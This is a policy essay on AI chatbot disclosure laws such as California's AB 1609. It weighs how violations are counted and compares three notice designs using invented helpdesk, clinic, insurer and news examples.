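How a disclosure law defines a violation can matter more than the size of its penalties. AB 1609, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it, allows penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, and only public prosecutors can seek them. If an unlabelled chatbot counts as one violation, the maximum first penalty of $5,000 would be negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. If each conversation counts, 1,000 of them could cost the company almost $10 million.

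Fines also do not help the person who received the message or decision. If a firm skipped a review it owed, ordering it to carry out the review is a better remedy, because a policyholder might then get her care.

California's older bot law exempts a person who discloses the bot from liability under that law. Under AB 1609, complying with its duties doesn't excuse a breach of any other law. The bot law's approach is reasonable if disclosure protects only against claims about hiding the chatbot, and not against claims over a false promise about refunds. Whether a warning may limit liability further is mostly a question of values, though evidence about who could have prevented the loss at lower cost should weigh heavily.

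### Three designs and the four examples

The trigger affects all the other choices, and its options are easiest to compare on the same cases.

| Example | Notice only where silence misleads | Notice always | Notice unless a named person reviewed the output and answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk chat | If the window suggests a person, as "Emma" with a photograph does | In every chat | In every chat where the system replies without review |
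| Clinic message | On medical messages that no doctor read | "Written with the help of AI" on every AI draft | On every message that no doctor read |
| Insurer's refusal | If the plan or letter implies that a doctor decided and none did | "We use AI in handling claims" on every letter | On every refusal without a named doctor's review |
| News summary | If readers assume an editor checked it and none did | On every AI summary | On every summary that no editor checked |

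A rule that requires a notice only where silence would mislead most people fails to warn the minority who take a plain, nameless chat window for a person. It also favours the newspaper with the worse reputation, which would not need a notice because its readers never assumed that anyone checked its articles.

A universal AI notice warns people too often. It puts the same label on a summary that an editor corrected line by line and on one that nobody read, so a careful newspaper loses readers' trust and gets no credit for the editor's work. The notice is nearly useless for an insurer, because software is involved in every claim and every letter would carry the same sentence.

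The exemption for reviewed output encourages sham review. Suppose the invented shop with 100,000 chats a year sends five replies in each and wants to drop the notice. It could hire one employee to approve all 500,000 replies, who would have about 14 seconds for each in a working year of 2,000 hours. A person would have approved every reply, and a regulator would have to argue about whether 14 seconds is enough for proper review.

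These invented numbers for a month at the clinic illustrate how much a disclosure duty depends on honesty. AI drafts 1,000 messages. Doctors read 700 of them and send 200 without reading them. The software sends the other 100 automatically. In each group, 60% of the messages are medical and the rest are about scheduling.

| Design | Notices sent | Notices on messages a doctor read | Unread medical messages with no notice |
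|---|---|---|---|
| Only where silence misleads | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Always | 1,000 | 700 | 0 |
| Unless a named doctor reviewed it | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Only where silence misleads, if the clinic counts a click as reading | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| Unless a named doctor reviewed it, if the clinic counts a click as reading | 100 | 0 | 120 |

The two narrower designs work well if the clinic is honest, but fail equally if it counts a click as reading. Dishonesty doesn't affect the universal notice, but only because "Written with the help of AI" gives no information about whether a doctor read the message. All 1,000 messages carry the same line, so patients can't tell which 300 no doctor saw.

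A variant could fix part of this by making the clinic put either "Dr Lowe read this message" or "No doctor has read this message" on every AI-drafted message. A missing line would no longer be ambiguous. A clinic that counted clicks as reading would also have to make an express false claim 200 times a month, and American deception law presumes that express claims are material. Patients might learn to skip a line that appears on every message, although a line that varies is harder to skip than a fixed one. Nobody appears to have tested this, and a clinic could do so within a few weeks.

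Even an honest notice is a poor substitute for having a doctor review an insurer's refusal. A rule that accepts either review or notice would let the insurer print "No doctor reviewed this refusal" and keep the money it would have spent on the doctor. California's SB 1120 does not give insurers that choice. Legislators could also require human review of other decisions where a mistake does serious harm and the person can't go elsewhere, such as refusing someone a home or a disability benefit. How many decisions to include depends partly on evidence about whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes, and partly on how much the public will pay for reviewers through premiums and taxes.
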